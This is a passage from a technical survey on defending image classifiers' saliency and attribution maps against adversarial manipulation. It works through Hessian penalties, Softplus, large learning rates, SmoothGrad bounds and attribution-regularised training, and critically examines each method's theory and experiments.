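where the $\xi_i$ are now the eigenvalues of the score's Hessian at $x$ itself. This makes the bound easy to compute, but it isn't a guarantee. The proof replaces the change in the gradient with $H(x'-x)$, a first-order approximation that is exact only if the Hessian is the same throughout the neighbourhood. In the example with $\beta = 1{,}000$, the Hessian at $(1, 1.01)$ has a largest eigenvalue of about 0.09 in absolute value, because the corner is still some way off. The formula therefore predicts a change of at most 0.0013 on the way to $(1.01,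 1)$, and the actual change is 1.41.

Any penalty applied only at the training images has the same gap, because it can flatten the function at those points and still leave a sharp bend a short distance away.

### Softplus, weight decay and a Hessian penalty

In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues left the trained ReLU network unchanged and used Softplus only to compute the explanation, with $\beta$ around 1. They proved that for a one-layer network this amounts to averaging gradients over noise, much as SmoothGrad does. They also ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed maps, and the manipulated maps resembled the attacker's target less closely than they did without smoothing.

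The drawback is that the map then describes a different network from the one that makes the prediction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* measured this difference by swapping the activations of a trained ResNet-50, which reduced its accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to 10%. This is the earlier example of stable maps at chance accuracy.

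The 2020 paper moves the smoothing into training, so that the same network predicts and explains. Dombrowski and colleagues first bound the Hessian of a fully connected Softplus network with $L$ layers. If $m_l$ is the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix in layer $l$, then

$$\|H\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\; m_1 m_2 \cdots m_L\,\big(m_1 + m_1 m_2 + \dots + m_1 m_2 \cdots m_L\big)$$

The formula suggests lowering curvature by training with a small $\beta$ or by using weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Dombrowski and colleagues add a third method, penalising the squared Hessian norm in the training loss.

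The bound is far too loose to predict a real network's Hessian norm. The CIFAR-10 network has six layers of weights, with an average weight norm of 30 without weight decay and with $\beta = 10$. For a fully connected network with that norm in every layer, the bound would be about $10^{18}$, whereas the Hessian norm measured for the CIFAR-10 network was 504.

Dombrowski and colleagues show that a Softplus network with one $\beta$ can compute exactly the same function as a network with another if its first and last layers and its biases are rescaled. A small $\beta$ therefore doesn't limit which functions the network can compute. It helped in practice because training did not produce this rescaling, and the weight norms stayed similar across values of $\beta$.

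ReLU is the limit of infinite $\beta$, where the bound becomes infinite. A separate bound for ReLU networks adds up a product of squared weight norms for each kink the path crosses. Weight decay lowers this bound too, but the bound doesn't shrink as the perturbation shrinks, since even a tiny step can cross a kink.

Computing the Hessian penalty exactly would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead draw a vector $v$ of independent standard normal numbers and use the identity

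$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2$$

The product $Hv$ is the gradient of the scalar $v^\top\nabla S$, so computing it takes only two backward passes. One random vector per image was enough to estimate the norm to within about 6%. The method works only for Softplus networks, because the Hessian of a ReLU network's score is zero almost everywhere.

They trained more than 100 networks on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the three remedies. To test stability, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and computed the Pearson correlation between the saliency maps before and after. The table shows a selection, with noise at 2.5% of the input range.

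| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Map correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ReLU | none | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| 0.01 | ReLU | none | 81.4% | 0.64 | – |
| none | Softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| none | Softplus, $\beta=1$ | none | 85.6% | 0.61 | 59 |
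| none | Softplus, $\beta=10$ | $10^{-6}$ | 85.7% | 0.73 | 21 |
| none | Softplus, $\beta=10$ | $10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
| none | Softplus, $\beta=10$ | $10^{-3}$ | 82.4% | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| 0.005 | Softplus, $\beta=10$ | $10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 0.72 | 3.7 |

Each remedy worked on its own, and up to a point none of them reduced accuracy. The Hessian penalty was the most effective, raising the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 with accuracy unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend combining all three. Their featured combination (weight decay of 0.0005, $\beta = 10$ and a penalty of $10^{-6}$) reached a correlation of 0.73 and an accuracy of about 88%. The same penalty without weight decay also reached 0.73, so weight decay improved accuracy here but not the correlation.

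The featured network also improved other kinds of map. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which was already the most stable method.

The last row of the table is a problem for the theory. Its network has the same accuracy as the one two rows above and less than half the Hessian norm, yet its maps are less stable. A likely explanation is that strong weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. The 2019 theorem depends on the ratio of the Hessian to the gradient, and a correlation between maps ignores their overall scale, so shrinking both together wouldn't make the maps more stable. The paper doesn't report gradient lengths, so this is a guess. Still, the comparison suggests that a penalty should measure curvature relative to the gradient rather than the raw Hessian norm.

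The larger weakness is that the test uses random noise, not noise chosen to damage the attribution map, although Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images "adversarially perturbed". For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the expected squared change in the gradient is about $s^2\|H\|_F^2$, where $H$ is the Hessian, by the identity they use to estimate their penalty. The experiment therefore measures almost exactly the quantity that the penalty lowers.

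An attacker can instead push along the most curved direction, where a step of length $r$ changes the gradient by about $r\max_i|\xi_i|$. Random noise of the same length typically changes it by only $r\|H\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. If nearly all the curvature is in one direction, the attacker changes the gradient about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as random noise does, a factor of about 55 on CIFAR-10. The penalty should still help against such an attacker, because no eigenvalue can exceed the Frobenius norm, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less when the random noise was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels black or white.

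### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues target the worst direction instead of the average one, and their method works for ReLU networks. The class score has no useful Hessian in these networks, so they use the Hessian of the training loss, which is smooth because the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities is smooth.

Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the class scores, $w_i = \nabla_x S_i$. With the probabilities $p_i$ and labels $y_i$ collected into vectors, the earlier formula for the loss gradient becomes

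$$\nabla_x L = W(p - y)$$

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, $W$ is constant. When the input moves by a small $\delta$, only the probabilities change, by $(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W^\top\delta$. Multiplying by $W$ gives the change in the loss gradient, so the Hessian of the loss is

$$\tilde H = W\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

Wang and colleagues take this formula from Singla and co-workers. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, adds its largest eigenvalue to the loss, with a weight $\kappa$:

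$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\,\max_i \xi_i(\tilde H)\Big]$$

For CIFAR-10, $\tilde H$ has 3,072 rows and columns, but training never needs to build it. Wang and colleagues factor it as $BB^\top$, where $B$ has one column per class. The matrix $B^\top B$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues but only 10 rows and columns.

The case of two classes shows what the penalty acts on. With probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the middle matrix is

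$$\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and therefore

$$\tilde H = p(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top, \qquad \xi_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$$

If $w_1 - w_2$ has length 10, the eigenvalue is 25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.99$. The network can thus cut the penalty by 96% by becoming more confident, without changing either class gradient. Adversarial training has the same weakness, and its penalty is closely related. When the first class is the true one, the squared length of the loss gradient is $(1-p)^2\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, which is also 25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Smooth Surface Regularization penalizes confident predictions more heavily than adversarial training does, but both penalize the length of $w_1 - w_2$.

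The formula also implies that, with two classes, the penalised curvature can't rotate the map. For any small step $\delta$, the change $\tilde H\delta$ is a multiple of $w_1 - w_2$, and the loss gradient already points along that line. With more classes, the loss gradient can rotate inside a linear region, but the gradient of a class score is constant there. A saliency map of the class score therefore changes only at the kinks between regions, which the approximation leaves out. For example, a classifier with scores $S_1 = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and $S_2 = 0$ has the same eigenvalue, $p(1-p)$, at $(1, 1.01)$ and at $(1.01, 1)$, and the penalty doesn't account for the kink between them, where the gradient of $S_1$ switches from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$.

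Wang and colleagues nevertheless found smaller cosine distances after Smooth Surface Regularization than after ordinary training when they attacked CIFAR-10 networks. Cosine distance ignores a map's length, so shorter gradients alone can't explain this result. The penalty may also affect where the kinks lie or how far the gradient jumps at them, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this.

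The strength of the penalty needs tuning. After 25 epochs, training accuracy was 81% at the weakest setting tried and 62% at the strongest, which was three times the weakest. By some measures, such as top-$k$ intersection, the stronger settings did not make the maps more stable.

### Lower curvature from a larger learning rate

The most recent version of the argument drops the penalty. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour argue that ordinary training lowers input curvature if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is large enough.

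Training with a large learning rate can't converge to a minimum where the loss curves sharply. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter as $\frac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$, so training converges only if $a < 2/\eta$. The curvature must therefore be below 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and below 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Researchers call this limit the edge of stability. Training close to it with a large learning rate favours solutions where the loss is flat in the parameters.

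Attribution maps depend on flatness in the input, which is a different matter. The two are linked because each weight multiplies a signal that comes from the input. For a single weight with score $S = \theta\, h(x)$, the derivatives are $\partial S/\partial\theta = h$ and $\partial S/\partial x = \theta h'$, and so

$$\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta}\right)^2 \Big/\; \frac{h^2}{\theta^2 h'^2}$$

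For a whole network, the corresponding ratio is a sum over layers,

$$c(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the signal entering layer $l$ and $\theta_l$ that layer's weights. If a larger learning rate lowers the curvature in the parameters and doesn't lower $c(x)$, the limit on the curvature in the input falls as well.

By their Proposition 1, raising the learning rate does not increase the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, up to approximation. The result assumes a constant learning rate and training that has nearly converged to a stable solution. It also assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable in both parameters and inputs, and that $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

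These are strong assumptions. The main experiments use ReLU networks, which the smoothness condition excludes, and they let the learning rate decay. The researchers checked the condition on $c(x)$ only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where the ratio did rise with the learning rate. In the same network, the maps became less sensitive well before training converged, so the effect may not depend on the assumption of convergence.

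The Hessian here is that of the predicted class's log-probability. In a ReLU network it is the same matrix $\tilde H$ that Wang and colleagues penalise, so it has the same limitations. It shrinks when the network becomes more confident, and it omits the ReLU kinks.

The experimental results are better than the theory would justify. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette and attacked its maps, measuring the largest distance they could produce between maps scaled to length one. With a learning rate near the edge of stability, the average distance fell from 0.61 to 0.10 and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, with the same amount of computation per training step. The spread around both distances was wide (0.5 and 0.2), and each attack took only ten steps. They also deliberately set the comparison network's learning rate below the edge, so part of the gain may come from tuning.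 They compared their method with an "explicit curvature" penalty too, but that baseline penalises the length of the input gradient, so they did not test the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, became unstable when the whole network trained at a large learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues traced this to the final classification layer and trained that layer at a tenth of the rate used for the rest of the network. The distance between gradient-based maps then fell from 0.11 to 0.07 for the transformer ViT-B/16.

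### Why attention maps don't follow

Users of transformers often take the attention weights as the explanation instead of the gradient. For every patch, each attention layer computes weights over all the patches, and a softmax makes these weights positive and sum to 1. Because the explanation map consists of these weights, its stability doesn't depend directly on the input Hessian.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue in their Proposition 2 that the lower the minimum entropy a layer's weights can reach, the further an attacker can move them. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one patch receives all the weight. With four patches and no minimum, an attack could in principle move the weights from $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can't fall below 0.94, the weights can be no more concentrated than about $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, and moving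 the peak to another patch shifts them by only 0.85. If the minimum equals the maximum, the weights can't move at all because they must stay equal.

A large learning rate tends to enlarge the matrices that produce the attention scores, and by an earlier result of Zhai and co-workers, the minimum entropy of the attention weights falls roughly exponentially as these matrices grow. The same setting that flattens the gradient therefore gives an attacker more room to move the attention weights. The proposition describes only how far the weights could move, and a particular attack may move them less, so the paper claims only that the gains "often" fail to transfer.

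To test whether normalisation is responsible, the researchers replaced the softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. Large learning rates then made the attention maps more stable as well. The result depended heavily on the activation function, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, worked best. The change also rules out reusing pre-trained weights, and on STL-10, a dataset with little training data, stability on test images was harder to control. Keeping the softmax and raising its temperature would be simpler. This evens out the weights and makes them harder to change, but as they approach equality, the map stops showing which patches mattered.

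## The case for smoothing the explanation instead of the model

Most of the defences so far change how the network learns. Many people who need explanations can't do that, because they use a pre-trained model or can't afford to train a new one. They can smooth the explanation instead, by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input as SmoothGrad does. This doesn't change the model's weights, predictions or accuracy. It adds computation to each explanation instead of to training, so an explanation that uses 50 noisy copies takes 50 gradient computations instead of one.

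SmoothGrad was introduced to clean up speckled attribution maps, and researchers still use it for that. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies it to maps of pixel-level influence, using about 50 samples and noise at 5 to 20% of the input range, close to the original advice. The argument for using it against attackers as well is that averaging removes the sharp bends they exploit.

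### Averaging gradients blurs the model

Wang and colleagues make this precise in their Proposition 1. Let $\bar S(x)$ be the average score over Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla S(x+\eta) \;=\; \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\,S(x+\eta) \;=\; \nabla\bar S(x)$$

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples, and the right-hand side is the ordinary saliency map of $\bar S$. The two agree because the noise doesn't depend on $x$, so averaging and differentiating can happen in either order. With two input features, $\bar S$ is the Gaussian blur familiar from image editing, applied to the graph of the score. (It is the model that gets blurred, not the picture.)

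Blurring a ReLU network's score removes its creases. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the blurred function's gradient at $(1, 1.01)$ is $(0.53, 0.47)$, which is the SmoothGrad map from the earlier table. The blurred function's output there is 0.95, while the model's is 1. SmoothGrad is therefore an exact explanation of the blurred function, which differs slightly from the model, and this is also why averaging can lose detail.

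The same reasoning explains why the Softplus explanations of Dombrowski and colleagues match averaged gradients in a one-layer network. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so averaging its slope over noise gives the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, that probability is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which is exactly the slope of Softplus. Normal noise gives nearly the same result when its standard deviation at the ReLU's input is about $1.7/\beta$. In the two-feature example, noise of 0.1 in each feature produces noise of 0.14 at the ReLU's input. This corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 12, and Softplus with that $\beta$ also gives $(0.53, 0.47)$.

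In a deeper network, SmoothGrad and Softplus no longer match exactly, because SmoothGrad adds noise at the input that passes through every layer, while Softplus smooths each unit separately. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods' maps still looked alike, but they didn't prove a relation. Softplus needs much less computation because it takes only one forward and backward pass.

Wang and colleagues also propose a variant, Uniform Gradient, which replaces the Gaussian noise with uniform noise of radius $r$. They took the idea from a technique for smoothing 3D meshes that replaces each point with an aggregate of its neighbours within a set distance. Uniform noise gives equal weight to all copies within the radius and produces none outside it, whereas Gaussian noise gives more weight to copies close to the input and occasionally produces distant ones. If each feature's noise lies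 between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the map at $(1, 1.01)$ is $(0.55, 0.45)$. A crease that none of the copies can reach has no effect on the map.

### What the Lipschitz bound guarantees

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues covers SmoothGrad. If the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value anywhere, the SmoothGrad map is robust with

$$\lambda \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}$$

The proof bounds the Hessian of the blurred score. Because the Gaussian density is smooth, its derivatives can stand in for those of the network, and

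$$\nabla^2\bar S(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta\eta^\top - \sigma^2 I)\,S(x+\eta)\big]$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket contributes at most $F/\sigma^2$ to the largest eigenvalue. This theorem is correct, unlike the claim that small gradients are stable. It holds for ReLU networks and limits the curvature everywhere, not just at the training images. It requires a bounded output, so it applies to class probabilities, where $F = 1$, but not to the raw class scores of a ReLU network, which can grow without limit.

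The trouble is the size of the constant. With $F = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ can be as large as 200. The same kind of calculation for the gradient gives

$$\nabla\bar S(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\, S(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \|\nabla\bar S(x)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{F}{\sigma} \approx 8$$

Two vectors of length at most 8 can't differ by more than 16, so the theorem's bound of $200\,\|\delta\|$ is only useful when the perturbation's L2 length is below 0.08. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 = 1.74$. Within 0.08, the attacker could change only about 400 of those values, each by 1/255.

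A different $F$ doesn't help, because $F$ cancels when we compare the two limits. The theorem is informative only up to a distance of about $0.8\sigma$. To cover a perturbation of length 1.74, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.2, which is more than twice the pixel range. With that much noise, the noisy copies would no longer show the image.

This may seem surprising, since noise of 0.1 changes a typical pixel by 25 levels and the attacker changes it by only 8. A noisy copy typically lies 5.5 away from the image, three times as far as the attacked image. But that distance is spread over 3,072 directions. Along the one direction the attacker chooses, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the attack shifts the centre of the noisy copies by 17 standard deviations. The copies of the original image and those of the attacked image then hardly overlap, and nothing in the theorem forces the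 model to behave similarly on the two sets. (Certified variants, such as the one in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), change the method to obtain proofs for individual inputs.)

Wang and colleagues also show (Proposition 2) that SmoothGrad has a smaller upper bound on $\lambda$ than the saliency map if the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ within a distance $r$ of the input and $\sigma > \sqrt{rF/L}$. This result compares only upper bounds, so the method with the smaller bound can still have the less stable map.

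Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ again, cut off at $-2$ and $2$ so that $F = 2$. For $r = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the proposition requires $\sigma > 0.45$, so let $\sigma = 0.5$. The point $(1, 1.2)$ is more than 0.1 from the crease, so the saliency map is $(1, 0)$ everywhere within 0.1 of it. SmoothGrad gives $(0.61, 0.39)$ at $(1, 1.2)$ and $(0.56, 0.44)$ at $(1.05, 1.15)$. SmoothGrad is less stable than the saliency map here because its noise reaches the crease, which is outside the attacker's range.

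The theorem also applies to the exact average, but the experiments approximated it with 50 samples. At $(1, 1.01)$, the attribution for each noisy copy of the input goes entirely to one feature or the other. With 50 copies, the first feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs, about as much as the exact map changes between $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$. Fixing the noise in advance removes this variation, but the map is then an average of 50 piecewise constant maps, so it still jumps in steps of 0.02.

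### The same map from outputs alone

The formula for $\nabla\bar S(x)$ contains no gradient of the network, only its outputs on noisy inputs. This connects SmoothGrad to a different family of explanations. LIME, a popular method, perturbs an input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version called C-LIME, which perturbs continuous features with Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear regression. With unlimited samples, its slopes are

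$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{cov}\big(x+\eta,\; S(x+\eta)\big)$$

which is the SmoothGrad map. Someone who can query a model but can't see its weights can therefore estimate the same explanation, and any bound on the exact SmoothGrad map also holds for C-LIME.

Agarwal and colleagues prove such a bound without limiting the output. If no gradient of the score is longer than $G$, they state that both methods have a Lipschitz constant of $G/(2\sigma)$. The constant is too small. For $S(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the smoothed slope at zero rises at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$. The proof loses a factor of 2 when it replaces the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that integral. A corrected bound is

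$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma} \approx \frac{0.8\,G}{\sigma}$$

This restores part of the argument for adversarial training. Some multiple of the gradient's length bounds $\lambda$ for SmoothGrad, though none can for a saliency map, so a network with smaller gradients everywhere has a more stable raw SmoothGrad map. However, the bound is informative only up to a distance of $2.5\sigma$, or 0.25 when $\sigma = 0.1$, because two gradients of length $G$ can differ by at most $2G$.

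SmoothGrad also does not protect a rescaled heatmap. For $|x|$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, it gives a slope of $-0.08$ at $-0.01$ and $0.08$ at $0.01$, while the saliency map jumps from $-1$ to $1$ between the same points. The raw change is much smaller, but after normalisation both maps reverse completely. Averaging works well for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ because the gradients on either side of the crease highlight different features and mix. When the gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel, and a small change in the input can easily change the direction of the small vector that remains.

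Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks on tabular data with 2 to 15 features, such as financial data on Polish companies. They drew 10 random neighbours for each test case, with noise of 0.1 per feature, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. With $\sigma = 1$, the average of these changes fell towards zero as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples and was more stable than C-LIME. These conditions are easy because the neighbours were random, not adversarial, and typically lay less than 0.4 away, well inside $2.5\sigma$. Contrary to the bound, both methods needed fewer samples to become stable when $\sigma$ was smaller. Most of the change at low sample counts was probably sampling error, which shrinks when the noisy copies stay closer together.

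The guarantee also assumes a fixed model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while its LIME explanations looked harmless.

### Attacks on smoothed maps

We can conclude little from the theory about perturbations of realistic size, so the case for smoothing depends on experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues began with images they had manipulated to fool an unsmoothed method. As they raised SmoothGrad's noise level, the original map gradually reappeared. SmoothGrad also withstood direct attacks about as well as Softplus did.

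Wang and colleagues ran a larger test on naturally trained networks, with 1,000 images from ImageNet and 500 from CIFAR-10. They attacked each type of map directly for 50 steps, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels per pixel. They multiplied every map by the input, even where the usual definition doesn't. The table gives their results for the attack on the top $k$ pixels, where $k$ is 1,000 for ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-10. Each value is the area under the curve of a measure plotted against the budget, with the budget on a logarithmic scale, so a map whose top pixels never changed would score 3 for intersection. Higher is better for intersection and rank correlation, and lower is better for the other two measures.

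| Dataset | Measure | Saliency map | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top-$k$ intersection | 0.73 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet | Rank correlation | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 2.15 |
| ImageNet | Mass-centre shift | 22.45 | 14.17 | 9.74 | 5.81 |
| ImageNet | Cosine distance | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top-$k$ intersection | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 2.94 |
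| CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation | 1.85 | 1.96 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mass-centre shift | 2.93 | 3.05 | 1.97 | 3.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cosine distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

On ImageNet, smoothing helped by every measure. Cosine distance fell from 0.93 for saliency maps to 0.49 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Uniform Gradient. But the attack still replaced about half of the top 1,000 pixels on average, based on dividing the intersection by 3.

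The CIFAR-10 results are much less encouraging. SmoothGrad lowered the cosine distance only from 0.70 to 0.62, and its rank correlation was worse than the saliency map's. Integrated gradients, which involve no noise, did slightly better than SmoothGrad on three of the four measures. Only Uniform Gradient's intersection of 2.94 stands out, and it is hard to believe because it means that 98% of the top pixels survived an attack that damaged the rest of the map as badly as before. It may be an artefact, since Uniform Gradient scored between 2.94 and 2.98 in every CIFAR-10 test in the paper, whatever the attack or training method.

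Wang and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad suits small images and Uniform Gradient large ones, but the noise settings they used could be a simpler explanation. On ImageNet, they set the noise for both methods at 20% of the pixel range. On CIFAR-10, they used 10% (about 25 levels) for SmoothGrad but a radius of only 4 levels for Uniform Gradient. They kept the CIFAR-10 settings for a third dataset, of flower photographs, where the cosine distance under the top-$k$ attack fell from 0.53 to 0.28 with SmoothGrad but only to 0.50 with Uniform Gradient. Uniform Gradient also barely improved the cosine distance under the top-$k$ attack on CIFAR-10. The targeted attack on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this pattern, because Uniform Gradient reached 0.54 against SmoothGrad's 0.59.

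A conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues pointed out that the results included no measure of variability, and that the cases in which smoothing did not perform best could be random error. This is a serious objection for the CIFAR-10 differences, which are small. The ImageNet differences are large and consistent across measures, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Attacking a smoothed map directly takes a lot of computation, because every step must process all the noisy copies. Wang and colleagues therefore also used 200 ImageNet images to test whether a perturbation aimed at the plain saliency map would transfer to other maps. For an attack meant to move the saliency map's centre of mass, the cosine distance was 1.01 for the saliency map itself, 0.79 for integrated gradients, 0.47 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Uniform Gradient. They read this as evidence that smoothing lowers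 the risk from transferred attacks.

The numbers are also almost the same as those for the direct attacks on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different aims and used different numbers of images, but knowing about the smoothing apparently gave attackers almost no advantage. Either the attack that needs less compute already does most of the possible damage, or 50 steps weren't enough to exploit the smoothed maps, in which case the direct results overstate how robust smoothing is. Some of the remaining distance may not come from the attack, because two SmoothGrad maps of the same image also differ when each uses only 50 random copies.

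Later results are less favourable. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, averaged attributions over a ball around the input and attacked the averaged maps with perturbations of limited L2 length. On a standard network, smoothing raised the Kendall correlation between the maps before and after the attack from 0.150 to only 0.167 for saliency maps, but from 0.174 to 0.382 for integrated gradients.

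They repeated the test on three networks trained for robustness, two with penalties on changes in the attributions and one with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. TRADES alone raised the saliency map's correlation to 0.464, far more than smoothing had. Adding smoothing to the TRADES network lowered the correlation to 0.412. Smoothing also lowered it for one of the other two networks and left the third unchanged. Smoothing seems to be a substitute for robust training when retraining isn't possible, though a weak one for saliency maps, and it doesn't seem worth adding to a network already trained for robustness.

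Smoothing can also be built into the network during training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Rastogi, 2026) adds a Gaussian filter to an intermediate layer of an adversarially trained network to blur that layer's signals across neighbouring image positions. The filter was meant to address a side effect of adversarial training, which made maps sparser and more stable under changes to the input but still let them change when the prediction stayed the same and the class scores barely moved. In a study with 65 participants, people found the smoothed maps more sufficient and trustworthy, but they were judging the maps' appearance, not their resistance to attack. The approach also requires training the network, whereas SmoothGrad's main attraction is that it does not.

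The attacks so far all add a small number to each pixel, which is also how SmoothGrad makes its noisy copies. In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) evaluated methods that smooth the explanation or the model's decision surface, and found them robust mainly against such additive attacks. They could still manipulate the maps by combining additive changes with non-additive ones. A non-additive attack alters the image in another way, for example by warping it slightly. If a warp moves a sharp edge by one pixel, the values beside the edge can change by the full contrast between its two sides. The picture looks the same to a person, but the warped image can lie far outside the region that the noisy copies cover.

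## The case for training on the attributions themselves

Adversarial training, curvature penalties and smoothing stabilise the attribution map indirectly, through the gradient's length, the curvature or noise around the input. A more direct defence is to calculate how far an attacker can move the map and add that amount to the training loss. Supporters argue that training should optimise the map's stability itself, especially since robust predictions don't guarantee robust maps.

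### A general training objective

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote this idea in a general form:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\mu\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(A(x+\delta),A_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is an attribution attack with weight $\mu$. The target $A_T(x)$ is normally the map of the unperturbed image, but it could also be a map supplied by an expert. During training, the attack stops if the label changes.

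A second version places both terms inside the maximum, so that one perturbation attacks the label and the map together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\mu\,D\big(A(x+\delta),A_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

With $\mu=0$ this is adversarial training.

Ivankay and colleagues' own methods, AAT and AdvAAT, use the first and second versions respectively. In both, $A$ is integrated gradients with a black baseline, and $D=(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. They would have preferred to optimise rank correlation or top-$k$ intersection, but these change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient for training.

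Pearson correlation ignores a map's scale, so the network can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking its gradients. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the move from $(1,1.01)$ to $(1.01,1)$ gives $r=-1$ and the largest possible penalty, 1. But Pearson correlation is a loose substitute for rank correlation. In the five-feature example from the first section, an attack swapped two small scores. The original and attacked maps have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 but a Pearson correlation of 0.98, so the penalty is only 0.01.

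On the reduced ImageNet, AAT preserved 91% of the top 300 pixels under attack, compared with 81% for adversarial training and 8% for standard training. Its accuracy was 88.4%, close to the 89.1% of standard training and well above the 80.0% of adversarial training. However, attacks on the label reduced AAT's accuracy to 0.02%. A network can therefore have fairly stable maps and almost no prediction robustness, which supports treating the two as separate goals. The stability figures may be too high, because the test attack took only seven steps and used the same settings as the training attack.

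### Penalising changes in integrated gradients

The earliest of these methods came from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. They attribute the change in the loss between an image and its perturbed copy, using the original image as the baseline. Their first objective, IG-NORM, penalises the total size of these attributions:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\mu\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|A_{\text{IG}}^{L}(x+\delta;\,x)\big\|_1$$

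The superscript indicates that the attributions are for the loss. The second, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the same norm to the adversarial loss:

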